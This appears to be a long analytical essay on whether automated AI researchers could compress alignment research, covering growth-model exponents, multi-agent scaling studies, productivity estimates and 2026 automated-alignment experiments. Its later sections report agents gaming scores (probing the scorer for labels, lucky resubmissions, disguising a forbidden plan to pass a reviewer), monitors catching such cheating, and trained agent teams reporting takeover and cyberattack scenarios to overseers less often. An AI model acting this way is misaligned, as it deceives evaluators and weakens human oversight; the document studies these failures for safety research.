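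The job is unlikely to be a single serial chain, though. At the high end of the estimate, it would take a thousand human researchers 125 years. If 25 of those years were one of Soares's serial chunks, AI working at 150 times human speed would finish that chunk in two months. The other hundred years of work are divisible and would take a little over three weeks at the author's more cautious speedup of 1,500 times, for a total of just under three months. So an argument like Soares's does not refute the estimate, even if he was right about how much of the work is serial, as long as the serial part consists of thinking and the AI is that fast. Adding researchers would not be enough without faster thought and longer hours, because a hundred times as many would still need 15 months to two and a half years for the *low* end of the estimate.

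The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The author says the required speedup of 100 to 500 was an assumption and that the true figure might be only 10. The plan also depends on much lower prices. At Anthropic's figure of $22 an hour per agent, 100,000 agents working nonstop for three months would cost about $4.8 billion, or about $240 billion if an agent that thinks 50 times faster also costs 50 times as much to run.

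The estimate also assumes that the AI researchers do not wait for people. The author guesses that human supervisors could keep up with a tenfold speedup if they had help from methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, but not with a hundredfold one, because following the work in enough detail to check it is roughly as hard as doing it. The author therefore favors handing the work over to AI early. A developer who wants the full speedup has to trust the AI before seeing most of its results, and then needs enough lead time for the AI to finish.

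### The missing waiting time

The estimate does not account for time spent waiting. By the formula from the first section, 25 years of work can be finished in three months only if waiting took up less than 1% of the original 25 years. For 125 years of work, the limit is 0.2%. If waiting took up 2%, as in the earlier table, it alone would last six months for the 25 years of work and two and a half years for the 125.

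If each experiment runs for a week and depends on the result of the one before, only 13 fit into three months. If a problem that would occupy human researchers for decades needs 30 such experiments, the work takes at least seven months, however good the thinking between them is.

Those who think the work can be compressed can answer that much of it is conceptual in this scenario, and theorists do not have to wait for training runs. One participant in the online debate thinks researchers could in principle solve a large part of alignment by theory alone, with almost no computing power. Fast researchers could also plan further ahead, run many experiments in parallel and learn more from each. If they had centuries of thinking time between two training runs, they would presumably choose the second one very carefully.

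That is a reasonable answer for theory, but Leike's best evidence that alignment is solvable comes from empirical work. Anthropic improved its models in 2025 by changing the training data, retraining and measuring the results, and the improvement he describes took place over six months and several releases. If alignment progress keeps coming from this method, researchers will keep having to wait for training runs. Solving alignment by theory alone would involve little waiting, but the 2025 results are weak evidence that it can be done. The optimistic case relies on both the short wait of theoretical work and the evidence from empirical work.

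### The same labor makes AI more capable

The other objection, which Leike himself raised in 2022, is that an AI good at alignment research will be good at AI research in general. He expected the two kinds of research to be automated at about the same time, because most of the hours in experimental alignment work go to the same tasks as in other machine learning research. He concluded that building an alignment researcher would not change the overall pace of AI much, since AI research would be automated anyway. In 2026 he wrote that this automation had begun, and that there might not be much time left to work out how to align superintelligence.

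Even so, alignment research could gain more from the extra labor than capabilities research would. Capabilities research needs enormous computing power, which does not grow just because a company has more researchers. At the 20-fold speedup that Greenblatt and Lifland guessed for AutomatedCorp, which has no extra computing power, three months would bring five years of ordinary progress in capabilities. If alignment could advance by 25 years or more in the same three months, it would make at least five times as many years of progress as capabilities.

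This works only if alignment research needs less computing power, and Anthropic's position makes that doubtful. The company has argued that it must build frontier models to do safety research on them. When its researchers tried to catalog the concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, they thought finding all of them would take much more computation than training the model had taken.

Alignment progress also depends on what companies do with their AI researchers. A company that now spends 5% of its resources on alignment might keep spending 5%, which would buy far more research than before. Or it might fund alignment only where misbehavior gets in the way of a product, and work on problems that have not yet appeared could then receive almost nothing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt as calling the risk "very elastic to how much people try", and reports his view that international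 coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

Several years earlier, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, was fairly relaxed about general acceleration. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked him whether it would be good or bad if all AI work, including safety, went 20% faster. Christiano thought it would be roughly neutral for the long term, because everything would happen sooner. He also liked the prospect of a world with twice as many people in AI, half of whom cared about the long-term outcome, although it would leave less time to think about alignment. Soares later attacked a similar trade of calendar years for researchers.

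Christiano's answer supports compression less than it may seem to. Wiblin assumed in his question that safety research would speed up by the same 20%, so Christiano did not have to say whether it could. Christiano also did not claim that safety research can be divided among many workers as easily as other AI research. He welcomed the larger field because he thought its members would care about the right problems and handle them better. Rob Bensinger of MIRI disagreed with him about the uniform speedup, writing in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger 2019) that he would consider faster AI progress across the board bad news.

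Christiano was more concerned about a world in which clever thinking alone can drive AI forward. In that world, automating the thinking could leave little time between when AI can start to help with alignment and when an unsolved alignment problem becomes catastrophic. He expected steadier progress if AI depended mostly on hardware, because chips take time and capital to produce.

Estimates of how long that window will last are guesses. In the 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal, one participant gave roughly even odds that self-improving AI would become critical before AI had made much progress on alignment. Another expected five to ten years or more of useful alignment work from AI systems that were superhuman at it but not yet deceptive. Within three years of that guess, Leike listed models that had lied to their testers, at a time when AI systems were only beginning to take over the routine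 parts of alignment research.

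## What adding more researchers buys

The estimate that AI could fit decades of alignment research into three months counted a hundredfold increase in researchers as only a 10- to 20-fold gain. Economists who study growth apply the same kind of discount, using a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In its standard form,

growth of knowledge = constant × *A*^*φ* × *L*^*λ*

Here *A* is the knowledge a field already has and *L* is the research effort, for example the number of researchers. Past discoveries make new ones easier to find if the exponent *φ* (phi) is above zero, and harder if it is below zero, because the easy ideas have already been found. The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how the speed of discovery changes with the number of researchers. At *λ* = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. Below 1, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate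 one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". For example, firms racing for the same patent each pay for a research program, but only one gets the patent.

With *λ* = 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast (100^0.5 = 10). For them to make progress 20 times as fast, *λ* would have to be about 0.65.

The formula also gives the rate of exchange between labor and calendar time. Suppose a field needs a certain advance in knowledge and employs *L* researchers until it gets there. The time *T* that this takes obeys

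*T* × *L*^*λ* = constant

If the exponent *λ* is 1, only total researcher-years matter, and if it is 0, only calendar time matters. At 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers finish in a tenth of the time but use ten times as many researcher-years. *λ* is the closest thing economics has to a single measure of whether progress depends on time or on labor, but nobody knows its value very well.

### Estimates of λ

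Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted the formula to American data from 1948 to 2014. They measured knowledge by total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital) and effort by the estimated number of researchers. The best fit for *λ* was 1.33, which would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way. But the standard error was about 0.8, so they could not rule out a *λ* of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect.

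Productivity and the number of researchers both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so a low *λ* with ideas that stay fairly easy to find fits the data about as well as a high *λ* with ideas that rapidly get harder to find. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, the 67 years of observations contain as much information about *λ* as three years would if the two series were unrelated. They could separate the two effects better for the chess program Stockfish, but they measured input there by the number of tests its developers ran each day, which reflects computing more than people.

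Forecasters therefore often assume a value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes *λ* = 3/4 from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose own main estimate assumes *λ* = 1. It then calculates that a decade of growing AI research effort could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress. A meta-analysis that Erdil and colleagues cite found a much lower average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Studies that measured research effort by labor tended to give higher estimates.

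Small differences in the exponent have very large effects when the workforce grows this much. The table shows how long 25 years of progress would take with more researchers working at the same speed.

| *λ* | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 22 hours |
| 0.75 | 9.5 months | 9 days |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 0.2 | 10 years | 4 years |

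### A ceiling on useful effort

The 22-hour figure is not credible. Trammell argues that the standard formula fails here for any *λ* above zero, because it implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. At *λ* = 0.5, for instance, it implies that 1.3 billion times as many researchers would do a century's work in a day. His counterexample is a robot factory, which no number of engineers could make twice as productive in ten minutes.

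The same assumption appears in work on AI agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a rule for the score that *N* research agents reach after time *t*:

score = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* × log(*γt* + 1) × log(*βN* + 1)

Because of the logarithms, each doubling of a large team adds about the same amount to *g*, and the score levels off as *g* grows, which is a sensible description of diminishing returns. But the rule also implies that the score approaches 100 as the number of agents goes to infinity, however little time they have. It may work well for the team sizes people test and still be useless for a workforce a thousand times larger.

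Trammell's remedy is to add a second input. Useful effort is whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the technology for dividing the work, coordinating it and putting the results back together. If *Z* is the amount of effort that existing tools can put to use, the formula becomes

growth of knowledge = constant × *A*^*φ* × (the smaller of *L* and *Z*)^*λ*

If the tools can keep only 10,000 researchers usefully busy, a million will make no more progress than 10,000. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, historical data provide little evidence about this limit, and a better estimate of *λ* from the past would not help us find it.

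He is mainly interested in the software-only singularity, in which better algorithms let a company run ever more AI researchers on the same chips. If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as the research effort grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the effort grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

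Which of these cases holds matters for forecasts like the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. According to Trammell, the models that economists and forecasters have used so far leave out parallelization technology. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion of some kind, but thinks the usual case for it is incomplete, especially on timing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related but separate argument that each round of self-improvement probably needs some minimum time that better AI cannot reduce to zero.

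Alignment research mostly doesn't enlarge its own workforce, as research does in all three of Trammell's cases. A better test for honesty, for example, lets a company run more agents only if it leads the company to trust some that would otherwise have sat idle. The number of AI researchers available for alignment will grow with capabilities, whether or not alignment advances. So the three cases are forecasts about AI progress, but the ceiling also applies to alignment. If ways to divide alignment work improve more slowly than the workforce grows, the surplus agents will duplicate each other's results or work on capabilities.

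### Copies of the same researcher

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies of a model start with the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can start with the same background information. They can read each other's code and experiment logs without years of education. He also presumes they won't be tempted to leave and start a competitor. That could matter, because human inventors mostly collaborate inside a company. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang (2026), in *Ideas and Firm Dynamics When It Takes Two to Tango*, report that teams produce 80% of US patents, up from 45% in 1976, and that in nearly 90% of team patents the inventors work for the same firm. These figures don't show that larger teams invent faster.

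Trammell expects all this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. After that, coordination methods would have to keep improving as the number of agents grew.

Copies also share their blind spots. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard result in statistics shows how severe this can be. If *n* judges make errors whose correlation with each other is *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

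*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent judges, and a million copies are still worth about ten. Research is more than averaging opinions, so this is only an analogy for discovery. For a safety assessment it is nearly the literal situation, since a developer who asks a thousand copies whether a new model is safe may get the same mistake a thousand times. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did lose some of the diversity in their ideas. Trammell hopes that training copies differently will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but he describes today's lack of variety as a severe limitation.

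He proposes an experiment to find the limit beyond which extra agents stop helping. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. They could also test whether better coordination tools raise that limit. If progress slowed, they would have to tell whether the agents were duplicating each other's work or the remaining improvements were harder to find. Trammell's paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests another test. Someone could take the past improvements to NanoGPT and check which work independently, so that people could have found them at the same time, and which help only when they build on earlier ones. A similar study of alignment methods would be a far better test of Soares's claim about serial work than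 the example of Einstein.

### Teams of AI agents

Several studies from 2026 come close to the first of these experiments, although most of them measure software work rather than research. *Agensh* (2026) had teams of agents recreate existing programs and scored them by the share of tests that the new version passed. On the document converter pandoc, eight agents first exceeded 30% at the 90-minute checkpoint, 32 agents at 60 minutes, and 128 agents at 30 minutes, so 16 times as many agents took a third of the time. Since 16^0.4 is about 3, that corresponds to a *λ* of roughly 0.4, though the checkpoints are so coarse that the true figure could be quite different.

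The gains shrank as the teams grew. After six hours, a single agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9%, and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. The eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 agents added about four percentage points.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organizations, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists that post to a shared message board. Over 12 benchmarks, these organizations scored about as well as a lone agent that produced the same total amount of text, in about a third of the estimated time. If all nine agents count, this threefold speedup corresponds to a *λ* of 0.5. Eight agents working separately reached similar scores when a selection step chose the best attempt, but they took nearly twice as long as the organization. The full organization scored 39.0% on an advanced test of mathematical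 proofs, against 23.8% for a single agent, but it did not help on coding benchmarks.

The training mattered a great deal. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organization without this training, each did worse than it had alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This fits well with Trammell's view that the ability to use more workers is a technology someone has to develop. For AI agents, part of that technology is in the model itself.

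Coordination seems to cost little in small teams. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) tested up to 15 workers under a coordinating agent, which accounted for only 1.2 to 2.3% of the cost of running the models. How agents share what they learn makes more difference. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. Teams that shared their findings and had assigned roles produced programs that ran in 1.9 to 27.5% less time than those of agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9% less time than those of teams that shared without roles. Those ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing without roles was worse than not sharing at all, perhaps because agents that read about an early success all copied it.

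As teams grow, coordination starts to offset the gains from adding members. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents to a software task made each one more efficient at first, but the work of coordinating them then brought diminishing returns. The title refers to Fred Brooks's classic book about software projects, where he observed that the number of pairs who may have to talk to each other grows roughly with the square of the team's size. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and a team of a hundred has 4,950. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled groups from 10 to 20 agents and found that competent models generally produced more in total but less per agent, while some models that were worse at cooperating broke down completely.

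Brooks's problem also returns when people manage the agents. In the model of *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), each person on a project has AI agents. Adding people divides up the human work but increases the effort needed to keep everyone's intentions consistent and to merge what they produce. Faster agents increase the merging effort further, so the ideal number of people falls. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, expects human teams to grow while AI makes experiments cheaper and to shrink once it takes over enough of the members' tasks, with at most one peak in size.

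Very large teams can still be worth their cost on a hard problem with a clear answer. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced OpenAI's final proof on the Navier–Stokes equations. But those agents could tell when a step was valid, and the teams recreating pandoc had a set of tests to pass. An exponent of 0.4 or 0.5 from such tasks is a reasonable guess for alignment experiments with a clear score. It is probably too high for work where people disagree about which results are good, because combining the separate pieces of work is then much of the job.

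### Faster tasks and faster projects

Speeding up existing researchers avoids the duplication that *λ* measures, because it adds nobody to the team. Reports of faster work can still be misleading, since they usually cover individual tasks rather than research as a whole.

METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, had a language model read 5,305 records of its own staff's work with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. For seven people, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. But people tend to give AI tasks it is good at, and they also use it for tasks they would never have done by hand. For example, METR staff had AI build a diagram of how the tasks in a project depended on each other. Finishing such a diagram 20 times faster does not increase research output 20-fold.

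Other work doesn't speed up at all. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who codes four times faster but spends only half the day coding finishes the same work 1.6 times faster. The project may speed up less, because it has other bottlenecks.

This became a practical dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that staff estimated a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. The same document put the effect on Anthropic's overall progress well short of a doubling. Greenblatt's article for Redwood Research shows how both could be true. Suppose that all employees really did everything four times faster. They would still have the same computing power for their experiments, and Greenblatt guesses that algorithmic progress depends on the two inputs like this:

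speed of algorithmic progress = (speed of labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With a labor exponent of 0.55, staff working four times as fast would make algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of all AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff would not make larger, so overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. He doubts that the staff were working at four times their old speed, and puts the true figure at about 1.55. By the same calculation, that would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He also finds labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a true fourfold gain would make algorithmic progress between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast.

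Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output instead of the survey. If coding took half of staff time before AI and nothing else got faster, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research output per person in a standard economic model. Kwa's central estimate is lower, around 2.5, partly because AI may write longer code for the same function. Under Greenblatt's exponents, even a 2.8-fold increase in output per person would make research and development only 1.77 times faster.

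Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this analysis, and Kwa acknowledges a weakness in it. The analysis assumes people divide their time to get the most research done, but they may write more code because AI has made it fun. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

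One participant in the online discussion of Greenblatt's article pointed out that if a company's narrowest bottleneck becomes four times wider, the next narrowest will limit its speed. Another replied that the company would rearrange its work, doing more of what had become easier and less of what had not. How far it can do so depends on how well the easier work can substitute for the rest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a commentary on a study of AI coding tools, reports an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI-written code and human review, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. At 0.25, if the two inputs initially counted equally, an unlimited supply of code with the same amount of review would raise output by only 26%.

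### Alignment research and AI research in general

This gap between tasks and projects also exists in alignment research, and is probably wider there because alignment results are harder to check. If reviewing them takes more human judgment, review makes up a larger share of the project, and faster coding saves a smaller share of the total time.

Differences in the need for computing power may have the opposite effect. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 is a guess about research that depends on large experiments. Theoretical alignment work needs few of them, so labor should count for more, and a given increase in the speed of thought would produce more progress than it does in capabilities research. Alignment experiments on frontier models are closer to the research Greenblatt was describing. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) proposes linking AI benchmarks to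 the opportunities for faster progress in each field. On this evidence, alignment would need at least two entries, including one for theory and one for experiments on frontier models.

The benefit of adding researchers also depends on how capable they are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If that is true of alignment theory, *L* is the wrong thing to count. Experiments that test a model's behavior in thousands of situations are much less affected, because each test is useful even if the agent running it has no original ideas.

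Making agents better at working together may have a drawback for alignment. As training went on, the organizations in *Avalon-M1* still refused almost every harmful action, but in two of three test scenarios, about an AI takeover and a cyberattack, their members became less likely to report the problem to a human overseer. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded such reports, but they have not tested the explanation. A company that mainly wants faster software might not notice the change, but it would matter to alignment researchers, who would be relying on those same agents to tell them when something had gone wrong.

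## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose a method, write the code, run the experiment and report the results with little human help. The agents did very well, but the human researchers had picked problems on which a computer could score every attempt, and Anthropic both makes the agents and ran the tests.

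### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment, from April 2026, concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion. Both had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from those labels. With a good method the student ends up better than its teacher, and the score measures by how much:

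performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test examples, and the ceiling is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each in an isolated workspace, with a shared forum for findings and a store for code. They reached 0.97 within five more days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000 in total. With the invented accuracies above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

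The study doesn't measure a speedup. The agents got much further than the two researchers in almost as many days, but nobody knows how long the researchers would have needed to reach 0.97. The agents also put in far more labor, 800 hours (100 eight-hour days) compared with the researchers' 14 person-days. The agents were free to invent their own methods, while the researchers were tuning published ones.

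Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their teams had nine agents, so the experiment can't show how much faster ninety would have been. They also chose small models so that each training run would take less than two hours. If testing an idea takes ten such runs, each planned using the results of the last, it may take most of a day no matter how many other agents are working.

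Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One that scored 0.68 trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. A stranger one, which scored 0.75, keeps the examples where the teacher's label fits the way the student already groups similar examples internally. Wen and colleagues could understand and verify the solutions in far less time than they would have needed to think of them. This kept the human part of the work short, which matters for compression. They expect that part to get longer if developers keep rewarding agents only for results, since the agents may then produce ideas that are hard to verify.

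### The value of a vague hint

Identical copies of a model tend to produce identical ideas, which was one of Trammell's reasons for doubting how much extra copies can add. The April study measured this. Before the main run, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as trying tools for looking inside models or changing how much weight each training example gets. They also ran a team of nine without directions.

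Claude sorted all the ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The researchers then tracked the entropy of the agents' choices, which is highest when the agents are spread evenly over the families and zero when they are all in one. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without directions, which also improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Anthropic notes that this score was still almost triple the human score, which puts it a little under 0.7.

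A sentence of human guidance per agent accounted for a good part of the result. More guidance than that hurt performance in preliminary runs. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because it kept them from trying a quick test before committing to a full experiment. They did much worse when Claude had written a large pool of specific ideas for them in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the pool was concentrated in a few types of idea.

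### Where the methods stopped working

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the agents' methods are. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the apparent improvement may come from fitting that particular set.

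For a fairer test, the researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to new datasets for checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on code it made the student worse than its teacher. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

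The researchers then tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails at that scale. The tested method needs the larger model's own preferences, and the researchers suspect the problem was that they tried only one way of drawing these out. They still concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents worked with.

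The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or identified which model had written each program and which models tended to make mistakes. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring program by changing their answer to a single test example and checking whether the score rose. Others trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting values and kept the best result.

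Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but when the researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data even passed the usual check for this problem, a second test set from a different source, because that set contained the same patterns.

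### Ten kinds of misbehavior

Weak-to-strong supervision is an analogy for a future problem, but the second experiment, from August 2026, dealt with faults that developers already try to remove. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten of them, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to misbehave less.

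Four other agents first wrote a survey of the existing research. The five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could not see the test questions, which blocked some of the tricks from April. They also had to finish the paper before seeing any result, so they could not invent a justification afterward.

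On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The evaluator combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives lower scores to methods with uneven results. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

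The agents made progress on all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know existed. Most gains held up in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates whole conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalize.

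These improvements were partial. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete setup closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The forum and the literature survey seem to have helped the team. Without the forum, the figure fell from 23% to 17%, and without the survey, it fell from 29% to 21%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so these differences could partly be luck.

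### Twenty-eight human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

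On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. A score of zero doesn't mean an idea was worthless, because one benchmark that doesn't improve is enough to bring the score to zero.

More importantly, the comparison is unfair to the people because they wrote down one idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also note that the strongest alignment researchers, who work at the leading companies, might have done better with more time and resources.

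The agents' result is also exaggerated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. The people offered only about four ideas per fault, so their result is exaggerated less. The benchmark that the agents never saw corrects the evidence that their methods work at all, but not the estimate of how far they beat the human ideas.

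Trying 150 methods is also a real advantage, and it bears on calendar time. A person who designed, trained and evaluated two methods a day would need 15 working weeks to try as many as the agents tried in two days, or about fifty times as long. Each agent's use of the model cost roughly $4 an hour, while the study paid its human participants $150 an hour. The rate of two methods a day is an assumption, and a good researcher might need to try far fewer than 150. Still, Leike and others had hoped for this kind of gain, and a few years ago only people could do this work.

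Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues launched 30 new runs that each began with one of the human proposals, and these reached scores similar to those of 30 runs in which agents chose for themselves. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either, and the variety of a team's ideas was not clearly related to its success.

This seems to contradict the April study, in which different starting directions helped a lot. But those directions were vague, while the human proposals were specific, and specific ideas had failed in April too. The August agents also started with a literature survey, and perhaps their problems needed less variety. Converging on one idea does little harm if the idea is good and somebody has already found it. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on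 an approach that Wei and colleagues published in 2023.

That also limits what the result shows about the need for human guidance. People had chosen the ten faults, built the benchmarks and written the literature that the agents read. The agents worked without anyone suggesting what to try next, but such suggestions are a small part of setting a research direction.

### Cheating, and a model that aligned its successor

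Chen and colleagues had a monitor search the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent copied a benchmark's format into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

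The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the final reviewer was the same model as the agents it judged. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more intent on high scores could do worse, such as tampering with the scoring.

The August paper also includes an early test of the last step in Leike's plan, in which each AI system aligns the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten faults, while the released version, after Anthropic's full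 alignment training, scored 72%.

Sixty hours is very quick for this kind of work. But the audit measured only the ten faults Sonnet was working on, and Anthropic's own training has to cover many others. The early version had also seen some alignment data, so Sonnet did not start from nothing. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement survives the kind of heavy reinforcement learning that worried Leike in early 2025.

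### Unaided work inside AI companies

Controlled experiments test agents on prepared problems. AI companies have also begun to report how agents perform on the real tasks their researchers delegate to them, although these figures cover AI research in general, not just alignment.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

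In November the company published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Results also varied widely with the kind of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

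OpenAI's researchers seem to find the agents valuable anyway. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That implies the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 times in the poll of Anthropic's alignment managers a year earlier. The two surveys covered different companies and different kinds of research, so the comparison is only a rough sign of growth. Researchers at OpenAI still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may be starting to supply ideas as well as labor.

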